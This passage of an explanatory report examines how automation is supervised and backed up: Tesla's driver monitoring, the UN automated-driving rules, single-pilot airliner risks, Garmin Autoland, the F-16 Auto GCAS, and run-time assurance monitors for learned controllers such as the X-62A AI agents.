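### When the driver must watch throughout

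Far more cars have *supervised driver assistance*, or level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver remains responsible and must watch the road. According to UN Regulation No. 171, such systems "support – but do not replace – a driver". Only an automated driving system may allow the driver to disengage.

In slides published by the International Telecommunication Union, Bocharov (2021) warns that a poor system needs so many corrections that it interferes with driving, while a very good one encourages automation complacency.

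Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. At the time, the car checked the driver's engagement mainly by measuring the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel, which can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking.

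NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and published its findings when it closed the investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Those crashes killed 14 people. In more than half of the cases with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. Most drivers braked or steered only in the last second, or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak driver-engagement system with a feature that drivers could use in too many places.

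These numbers show what many of the drivers were doing when the automation failed. Many of them had more time to react than a driver in Tempe, who might not have noticed Elaine Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact. The numbers can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA collected data on crashes and not on the distances that other Teslas covered safely.

Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023, nearly all it had sold in the United States. An over-the-air software update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on automatic steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing crashes involving updated cars and the results of its own tests. It also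 noted that part of the remedy required the owner's consent and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

Tesla has since relied more on the camera. In 2024 it began to let drivers using its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), skip the steering-wheel check as long as the camera detected that they were watching the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the system had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. Two months later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version would allow drivers to text in some traffic conditions. A system that lets drivers text while holding them responsible carries the risks of level 3, but it doesn't have to meet level 3 obligations such as giving the driver 10 seconds' notice to take over.

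In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that permit supervised systems to use features it had previously restricted. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, criticised the change for allowing risky "Level 2++" technology.

### The global regulation

The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, will cover many more vehicles and roads than No. 157. It fails only if more than one-fifth of the 62 parties to the UN agreement, meaning at least 13, object by the end of January 2027. An official of the UN working party expects it to take effect in January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and the parties that took part in the June vote supported it unanimously. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They work under a second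 treaty with identical rules, which each country must write into its own law. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 for an update of its voluntary guidance.

The regulation requires an automated system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The regulation divides features into two classes. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, features in the first class need a *fallback user* who takes over on request, and the car must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the car must stop in a mitigated risk condition. Features in the second class must work without a fallback user.

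In April 2026 SAE objected to draft guidance that implied a lower standard for stops in the second class. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's proposed correction, under which the aim in both classes would be to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

Regulation No. 157 sets many of its limits in seconds and metres. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits systems that work on many kinds of road, but it leaves more to the judgement of the authority that approves the car.

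GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals to tighten the handover rules, which Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council made for a UN meeting in October 2026. If the user was not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the car would have to abandon the handover and stop safely. It would gradually reduce its steering and braking as the user took over, and could increase them again if the car became unsafe. It would also have to suspend films and similar activities at the start of the handover, as No. 157 already requires.

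Another of their proposals concerns drivers who are daydreaming. It would count a user as suitably engaged only if they were physically able to operate the controls, were looking at relevant areas and had responded appropriately to the handover. What a person does is better evidence of awareness than where they look, although a single correct response may still be a reflex.

At the same meeting, Japan raised the problem of *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions. Investigators in Tempe could trace the crash through the labels and predicted paths that Uber's software had recorded, but an end-to-end model may not produce intermediate records like these. Japan proposed that regulators first identify the issues specific to these systems and then consider amendments.

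### Should conditional automation exist?

Waymo abandoned designs that hand control back to a driver and chose to build cars that need no driver. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had abandoned those designs after seeing some of its testers nap, put on make-up or use their phones at motorway speeds.

Critics argue, much as Bainbridge did, that people have to take over at the worst time and with little recent practice. Level 3 technology also creates challenges for the organisations that test and approve vehicles, as one expert mentioned during UN discussions in 2020 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

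Defenders of level 3 can reply that it removes the task people are worst at. A level 2 driver must watch for rare errors, and NHTSA's crash reviews show how badly drivers can fail at this. A level 3 driver only has to respond to a loud and escalating request to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops by itself, so taking over mostly spares the occupants an awkward or dangerous stop on the motorway.

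The strength of this defence depends on how well the car can manage without the driver. But a car that can always reach a safe stop alone is close to level 4, and the reasons for keeping a driver on call are then mainly cost and convenience. If the car can only stop in a lane of moving traffic, the driver is still part of the safety system, and the drivers who are slowest to take over matter more than the average ones. Regulation No. 157 lies between these two cases. Above 60 km/h it requires the car to be able to change lanes for a stop, but it accepts a stop in the current lane if the circumstances allow nothing better.

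Whether level 3 is safer than level 2 also depends on the kind of failure. When the car detects the problem, level 3 is probably safer, because the car warns the driver and keeps driving. When the failure is silent and the car does not detect it, an attentive level 2 driver may notice and intervene, while a level 3 driver has been told there is no need to watch the road. How much protection is lost depends on how many level 2 drivers are attentive, and the Tesla crashes suggest that manufacturers should not rely on drivers' attention.

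## One pilot in the cockpit: detecting sleep and incapacitation

Unlike a car, which can stop within seconds if its driver passes out, an airliner has to keep flying until someone or something lands it, and over an ocean that can take hours. The usual fallback is a second pilot. European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet and in most aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats.

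Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two alternatives to keeping two pilots on duty throughout a flight. In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCOs), one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In *single-pilot operations* (SiPOs), which would come later, one pilot handles the entire flight. EASA commissioned a research project, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, on whether either could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) answers that question for eMCOs.

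### What the second pilot does

On a two-pilot flight deck, one pilot flies and the other monitors. They share the navigation, radio calls and checklists, and check each other's actions and decisions. If an engine catches fire, for example, one pilot can stop the other from shutting down the wrong engine.

Each pilot also watches the other for signs of illness or drowsiness. Under the "two communication rule", a pilot should suspect a problem when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1971 study in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds.

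The researchers also surveyed 6,300 pilots. More than half had doubted a colleague's fitness to fly after seeing their eyes closed, and 543 after seeing them turn pale. Of the 4,161 who described a type of incapacitation or impairment, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned gastroenteritis. These figures don't show how often each problem occurs, because pilots chose whether to respond and the researchers counted each problem once per person.

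Sudden and complete incapacitation is much rarer. For pilots aged 55 to 64, estimates range from about 6 in 100 million to 1 in a million per hour. Doctors who assess pilots' fitness use a "1% rule", which allows roughly a 1% risk of incapacitation per year, or about one in a million per hour. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule is based on a second pilot reducing the risk by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. That factor applies to whole flights, including take-off and landing, so it may overstate how much a second pilot reduces the risk during the cruise.

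Two pilots are little protection against a cause that disables both. In the Helios Airways accident of 2005, both pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. Having two pilots on board also does not help if one is outside the cockpit when needed. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately crashed the aircraft.

### Waking up to an engine fire

Rutten and colleagues listed events that can occur during cruise, such as a fuel leak or a thunderstorm ahead, and examined what would change in each case if one pilot were resting. They drew on published research, industry interviews, the survey and two simulator experiments.

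*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. *Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking, and earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. Five crews arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany at 3 a.m., after three to four hours' sleep. Later that morning, each captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat.

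For three of the crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes into the rest period, and the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after the closure. The other two crews completed a 2.5-hour rest period and had the same engine fire 40 minutes later.

The crews with a newly woken first officer were almost as fast as the others, releasing the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 minutes. However, one of the three woken first officers felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. The test was also fairly mild, because the two woken first officers with usable sleep recordings had come out of light sleep. It mainly measured speed, which sleep inertia generally affects less than accuracy.

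Four of the five captains also reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that in an emergency, the pilot who had stayed awake might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken. The experiment cannot show how much of this fatigue came from being alone, because the captains had slept little and could not have coffee or food, and no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout.

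### Handling an emergency alone

The second experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited outside, awake. To represent sleep inertia, the procedure barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the first officer's call.

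In one scenario, two hydraulic systems failed. The first officers carried out the checklists correctly but rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, with individual ratings ranging from 0 to 10. The autopilot kept working, and several pilots said the task would have been much harder in an older or less automated aircraft. One first officer accidentally switched the autopilot off seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this triggered another warning.

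In the other scenario, a passenger became ill and eventually had a heart attack. The median workload was lower, at 4.0. Four first officers called the captain back after the first or second message from the cabin, while five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Those who called early tended to have less work to do alone. Some participants said they would have waited longer on a real flight, where waking a captain unnecessarily could be embarrassing and disrupt the rest plan.

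One first officer diverted to Lisbon without realising that the airport had closed because of strong crosswinds. He discovered the mistake when he reviewed his decision with the captain. A second pilot is there to catch this kind of error, but nine crews are too few to estimate how often it would happen.

Six of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule during the hydraulic failure and five during the medical emergency, often by helping with calculations or decisions. Several pilots said that a fixed wait felt artificial. A safety case that depended on this rule would therefore depend on captains sitting idle during an emergency. Letting them decide when they are ready is not a good alternative, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

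### Oxygen masks and toilet breaks

Some emergencies allow no time for a proper handover. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet (about 10,700 m), a person can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues assume that the aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, as some already can, but they could not establish whether a newly woken pilot would get the mask on in time.

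Toilet breaks are a much more common problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, about as long as the planned rest periods of 2 to 2.5 hours, during which the lone pilot must stay strapped in. Illness or menstruation can make a visit urgent. A pilot who has to leave the controls counts as incapacitated, and the resting pilot who takes over may be only half awake. Simons and colleagues consider nappies and urine collectors unacceptable for airline pilots. Participants in the A320 experiment thought that going without a toilet break could be a bigger problem than fatigue.

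### How an aircraft could sense a pilot's condition

A sleeping pilot cannot notice that the other pilot has become unfit to fly, so the aircraft needs another way to detect it. The table compares the main options that Rutten and colleagues considered.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, usually filmed by a camera | Drowsiness, closed eyes, a fixed stare | Sunglasses, changing light, a head turned away |
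| Heart rate, from sensors on the body or in the seat, or from a camera | A stopped heart, stress, fatigue | Movement and talking disturb the signal; chest sensors are accurate but intrusive |
| Brain activity, from electrodes on the head | Sleep or loss of consciousness | Electrical interference; discomfort |
| Control inputs | Long inactivity or nonsensical commands | A healthy pilot may have nothing to do for long periods of the cruise |
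| Responses to prompts | Whether the pilot can react | People may respond automatically while barely alert |

Some airliners already monitor control inputs. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor measures the time since a pilot last used certain switches or the radio transmitter, and displays a message if that time exceeds a limit. This timer needs no learned component. Airbus was developing a similar device in the early 2000s, but a study of 28 flights found that control inputs alone could not reliably reveal fatigue.

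Trains have long used prompts that require the driver to operate a "dead man's switch" regularly. If the driver doesn't, the train gives a warning and then brakes. In the 2003 rail accident at Waterfall, Australia, the driver was incapacitated but the foot pedal remained activated.

Camera systems that track gaze and eyelids normally use machine-learned components, as they do in cars. Researchers have also proposed a machine-learning system that would compare a pilot's actions with what the situation requires. It would have to detect confusion in a pilot who is awake and pressing buttons, which is much harder than detecting closed eyes.

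No single instrument can detect every kind of incapacitation. Privacy law and pilots' objections may also rule out medical sensors. A co-pilot can notice sweating or an illogical command and ask what is wrong. Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle symptoms, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between those checks, help would arrive after 7.5 minutes on average, compared with the 90 seconds a colleague took in the 1971 study.

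### False alarms and misses

A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but may not react until the pilot has been unconscious for several minutes. Suppose a monitor gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In a million hours of solo flying, it would sound about 1,000 times by mistake and at most about once for a real collapse, based on the upper estimate of one sudden collapse per million hours.

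A false alarm would sound in only one of every 400 rest periods of 2.5 hours, so any one crew would seldom hear one. But a resting pilot who did hear the alarm would have good reason to assume it was false. A larger share of alarms would be real if the monitor also detected drowsiness, which is much more common than collapse.

A false alarm interrupts the resting pilot's sleep and may leave both pilots tired for the landing. It could even force a diversion if the airline had planned a longer flight on the assumption that both would rest. The monitor could reduce unnecessary awakenings by first prompting the pilot at the controls to press a button, and waking the other only if there was no response. This would slightly delay every genuine alarm, and if prompts were frequent, pilots might start pressing the button by reflex.

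If the monitor misses a collapse, an aircraft on autopilot may fly on safely for some time, but nobody will respond to a fire, a new instruction from air traffic control or a further failure. One event, such as a loss of cabin pressure, can both disable the pilot and create the emergency. The collapse could also go undetected for a long time. In the A320 experiment, the captain was responsible for waking the first officer, which a collapsed captain could not have done.

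Even after a correct alarm, the resting pilot may need several minutes to reach the cockpit and longer to think clearly. Detecting the flying pilot's collapse a minute sooner would therefore help less than an autopilot that keeps working despite other failures. Rutten and colleagues think the autopilot would have to be more robust than the current industry standard. It would also need to avoid other aircraft and descend after a loss of cabin pressure without a pilot's help, and Airbus already offers both functions.

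### The verdict and the dispute

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew operations. They identified incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems.

This does not mean that the researchers measured a higher accident rate. Manufacturers had not given them details of several proposed systems, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work, and more information might change their assessment of some hazards. The loss of cross-checking looks harder to resolve, because they found no technology or procedure that could make up for the missing second pilot. Software might check predictable tasks, but not every decision.

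EASA accepted the conclusion, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (June 2025). The agency now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights before it considers removing one pilot. It had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long periods of the cruise, provided that airlines add suitable systems, procedures and training. Pilots already fly alone while a colleague visits the toilet or takes a *controlled rest* of up to 45 minutes. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns to rest, and using one pilot for much of the cruise could reduce that number. A research consortium writes on CORDIS, the EU's research database,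 that growing air traffic is increasing pilots' workload and the demand for pilots, and presents automated assistance as a response.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects to removing "highly qualified safety professionals" from the flight deck. It believes the real aim is to stretch the limits on pilots' working hours, and the industry's next step will be single-pilot flights. Rutten and colleagues' economic analysis gives some support to the claim about working hours. They did not expect significant savings unless regulators relaxed the limits, and they found no indication that regulators would do so.

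In a statement reprinted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation IFALPA called the result "a clear validation" of its concerns but acknowledged that it was not a final verdict. Both sides have a commercial interest, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots and unions want to protect jobs. On the evidence so far, the unions are right that nobody has shown the proposal to be safe enough, but the experiments were too small to show how much less safe it would be.

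### Garmin's Autoland

Many light aircraft fly with only one pilot, so if that pilot collapses, there may be nobody on board who can land the plane. The American company Garmin developed Autoland for this situation. Autoland gives these aircraft a fallback they lacked, whereas extended minimum-crew operations would weaken an existing one.

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It can also start automatically, for example when the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for too long. The system takes control and chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. It radios air traffic control about the emergency and shows passengers what is happening. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot who is able to fly can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the controls.

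Autoland appears to consist entirely of conventional software. Detecting an inactive pilot requires only a timer. The system compares airports using stored data, weather reports and written criteria, and it finds the runway by satellite navigation rather than by using a neural network to recognise it in camera images.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, to an airport near Denver. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland in February 2025. It was carrying two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet (7,000 m). Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing.

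An early report, AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said the pilot had become incapacitated. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reported that the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said both pilots had remained conscious and capable. According to FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, they put on oxygen masks and, after some confusion, decided to monitor the system instead of switching it off because the flying conditions were complex. US authorities were reviewing the incident at the end of December.

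The flight is good evidence that Autoland can complete a landing in a real emergency, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot, because it took over from two pilots who could still fly. The unnecessary takeover did little harm, since the pilots could cancel it and a suitable airport was within reach. An airliner over an ocean might be two or three hours from a runway, and an automatic system would have to handle any further failure on the way.

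## Backup controllers in fighter aircraft: Auto GCAS and the X-62A

Autoland takes over from a pilot who has stopped responding. The F-16 fighter's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, or Auto GCAS, can also override a pilot who is awake and moving the controls, but only in the last seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in autumn 2014.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. A warning voice in the cockpit called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him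 over the radio three times to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

Auto GCAS contains no learned component, but engineers now use the same arrangement to supervise learned controllers, with a neural network in the pilot's place.

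### How the system takes over

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that Auto GCAS combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. The recovery always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. The system takes control only when the predicted path comes within a set buffer of the terrain. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground, and the pilot can interrupt the recovery at any time.

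The system therefore reacts to how much room is left to recover, and a steep dive at high altitude does not trigger it. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance than the best escape a computer could in principle work out for each situation, and pilots trusted the fixed manoeuvre because it matched their training.

### Why avoiding the ground came third

Although Auto GCAS exists to prevent collisions, its designers ranked that requirement third, after doing no harm (first) and not interfering with the pilot (second).

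"Do no harm" covers cases in which an automatic pull-up would be dangerous. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, with a tanker a few metres away, or when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre. It must also not act on bad data. If a faulty sensor indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, the automatic recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* describes a related design that switches itself off if it cannot verify its orientation sensors.

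"Do not interfere" is mostly about preventing *nuisance activations*, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation in hand. Fighter pilots deliberately fly fast and low, and one said during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, the designers' account, therefore ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. As a hypothetical example, a system that prevents 98% of crashes when on, but that pilots switch off on half of their flights, would prevent about 49% overall, while one that prevents 90% and stays on would prevent the full 90%.

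To find out what counts as a nuisance activation, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before it would be too late to avoid the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation is not a nuisance. The system therefore has to act when between 1.5 and zero seconds are left.

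Pilots can also choose a "norm" mode with ordinary buffers or a "min" mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. They can also turn the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this option increased pilots' trust in it. Acceptance was still a problem, and a general quoted by the U.S. Air Force called the project a lesson in how to get "perhaps an unwilling customer" to embrace a technology that the statistics already supported.

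### The documented saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. By 2019 the count was eight pilots and seven aircraft, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). The Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The F-35 began receiving the system in 2019.

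Counting an Auto GCAS intervention as a save requires judging whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is easy if the pilot was unconscious, but harder if the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. The 1.5-second limit makes the counts more believable because the system waits until an alert pilot would have acted. The totals do not show how often the system intervened unnecessarily.

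### From the pilot to a neural network

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the unproven controller in this case is the human pilot. The guarantee comes from the monitor and the pull-up, so it doesn't depend on verifying the pilot's brain, which nobody can do.

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the general form of this design, the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

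- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network
- a simpler backup controller with proven behaviour
- a monitor that selects which of them controls the machine

The monitor and backup do not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain its network every night without verifying the other two again. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the main controller and does not replace it. If the network steers towards the ground every few minutes, the backup will keep the aircraft safe but will take over too often for the aircraft to be useful.

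### When to switch

The switching rule needs two sets of states. A *state* is a list of everything that determines how the machine will move, such as its position, speed and orientation.

The *safe set*, S, contains all states that break no safety limit at that moment. For an aircraft, it could be every state in which the height above the ground is greater than zero. Engineers usually describe it with a function *h* that is positive or zero inside the limits and negative outside them:

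*S = all states x for which h(x) ≥ 0*

The *recoverable set*, R, is smaller. It contains the states from which the backup can keep the machine inside S from then on:

*R = all states x in S from which the backup never leaves S*

Hobbs and colleagues instead call S the constraint set and R the safe set. In their example, a car is two feet (60 cm) from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in S, but no brakes could stop it in time, so it is not in R.

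A monitor that waits until the machine leaves S is too late. One that waits until the machine has left R is also too late, even though nothing has gone visibly wrong. It has to look one control step ahead. Let *x′* be the state that the machine would reach if it carried out the learned controller's next command:

*if x′ is in R, use the learned controller; otherwise, use the backup*

If the machine starts in R, this rule keeps it there. When *x′* is in R, the machine moves to another recoverable state. Otherwise, the backup takes over from the current state, which is still recoverable, so by definition the backup can handle it. The same argument applies at every later step. The prediction must also be accurate, and the machine must stay inside S between checks.

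The monitor cannot simulate the backup for ever, so it stops when the simulated machine reaches a state that engineers already know to be safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a constant height. A longer simulation lets the monitor recognise more states as recoverable, but it also gives errors in the model of the machine more time to grow.

### An illustrative calculation

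Suppose a learned controller is flying an aircraft that is sinking at 100 m/s over flat ground. The backup needs 0.5 seconds to roll the wings level and begin to pull up. It then accelerates the aircraft upwards at a net 4 g (39.2 m/s²), which is roughly a 5 g pull minus 1 g for gravity. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. These figures are invented for the example and are not the F-16's settings.

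| Part of the switching height | Calculation | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the pull-up | 100 × 0.5 | 50 m |
| Pull-up until the aircraft stops sinking | 100² ÷ (2 × 39.2) | 128 m |
| Height needed for the recovery | | 178 m |
| Buffer for errors in the map, sensors and model | chosen | 50 m |
| One monitor cycle | 100 × 0.1 | 10 m |
| Switching height | | 238 m |

The learned controller may continue at 240 m, because the aircraft will be at 230 m at the next check and the backup needs 228 m, including the buffer. At 230 m the monitor has to switch to the backup, and the aircraft then levels out about 52 m above the ground. At the 238 m threshold, the aircraft has 60 m to spare, or 0.6 seconds at 100 m/s, so the takeover would also meet the F-16's 1.5-second limit for avoiding nuisance takeovers.

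The pull-up distance depends on the square of the sink rate, so the height needed for recovery rises quickly as the aircraft sinks faster. At 200 m/s the recovery takes about 610 m, more than three times as much as at 100 m/s. The monitor must also allow for what the learned controller does during the last cycle. If the controller pushes the nose down and raises the sink rate from 100 to 102 m/s, the recovery takes another 6 m, which a prediction that assumed a constant sink rate would leave out.

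### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. It was the test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. In 2020 one of the programme's AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from four organisations flew the real aircraft in December 2022.

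In September 2023 the agents flew against a crewed F-16 in the first dogfights between an AI-controlled aircraft and a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1,930 km/h). The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to head-on engagements. It changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, a pace that would make it hard to fully verify the software after every change.

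Officials have not released the results of the dogfights, citing national security. They told Breaking Defense that the agents "performed well in general" (*In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*).

The agents learned to fight in billions of simulations that rewarded successful behaviour. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Without a penalty for breaking the wings, training does not teach an agent to avoid it. The team added structural limits and other safety rules before the agents flew the real aircraft. According to a DARPA video, the aircraft never violated human pilots' norms for safe flight.

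Live flight also produced what DARPA called "some differences" from the simulations, but no major problems. DARPA did not say what they were, so it is impossible to judge whether a monitor using the simulator's model would have predicted the aircraft's movements well enough.

Human safety pilots were on board throughout and could disengage the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but weak evidence of how well a person works as the backup. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds, and even the fastest drivers in takeover experiments seldom respond much sooner than that. Test pilots flying short, planned engagements are also much more likely to be paying attention than a lone safety driver on her 74th trip around the same route in Tempe.

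**Measuring trust.** In combat, the pilot of an AI-equipped fighter would manage the wider battle while the AI did the close-range flying. DARPA therefore wanted to know whether pilots would let the AI fly without intervening. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. Such measurements can show that a pilot is calm but not whether the calm is justified, since a complacent pilot might produce much the same readings as one with good reason to trust the AI.

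The work has continued with more realistic tasks. In May 2024 an AI agent flew Frank Kendall, then the Air Force Secretary, at more than 550 miles per hour (885 km/h) in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024: *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In December 2025 the defence company Raytheon announced that it would supply a new radar for the X-62A.

In tests in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to find and intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. The aircraft's behaviour now depended on what its sensor detected, whereas earlier agents had used simulated target data. In parallel tests, the school installed another company's agent and tried stronger safety rules that stop an agent from breaking limits set by the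 user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

AI agents have also flown aircraft other than the one-off X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit in a programme called VENOM. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that a pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

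None of these flights amounts to certification. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no route to certifying an aircraft under machine-learned control. Hobbs and colleagues consider run-time assurance the most likely route in the near term, because regulators could certify the monitor and backup rather than the learned controller. ASTM, an American standards body, has already published a standard with recommendations for doing this.

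### Sharing control instead of switching

A run-time assurance system called Guardrails was tested on the X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot stood in for the unproven controller and tried to break the limits, so the flights tested the monitor and backup but not their effect on a learned agent.

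Guardrails does not switch abruptly. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command*

The backup's share of control, λ, is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from the edge of the recoverable set and reaches 1 at the edge. Singletary and colleagues set λ to *e*^(−β*m*), where *m* is the remaining margin and β determines how sharply λ rises as the margin shrinks. The pilot has 95% of the control when β*m* is 3 and about 10% when it is 0.1.

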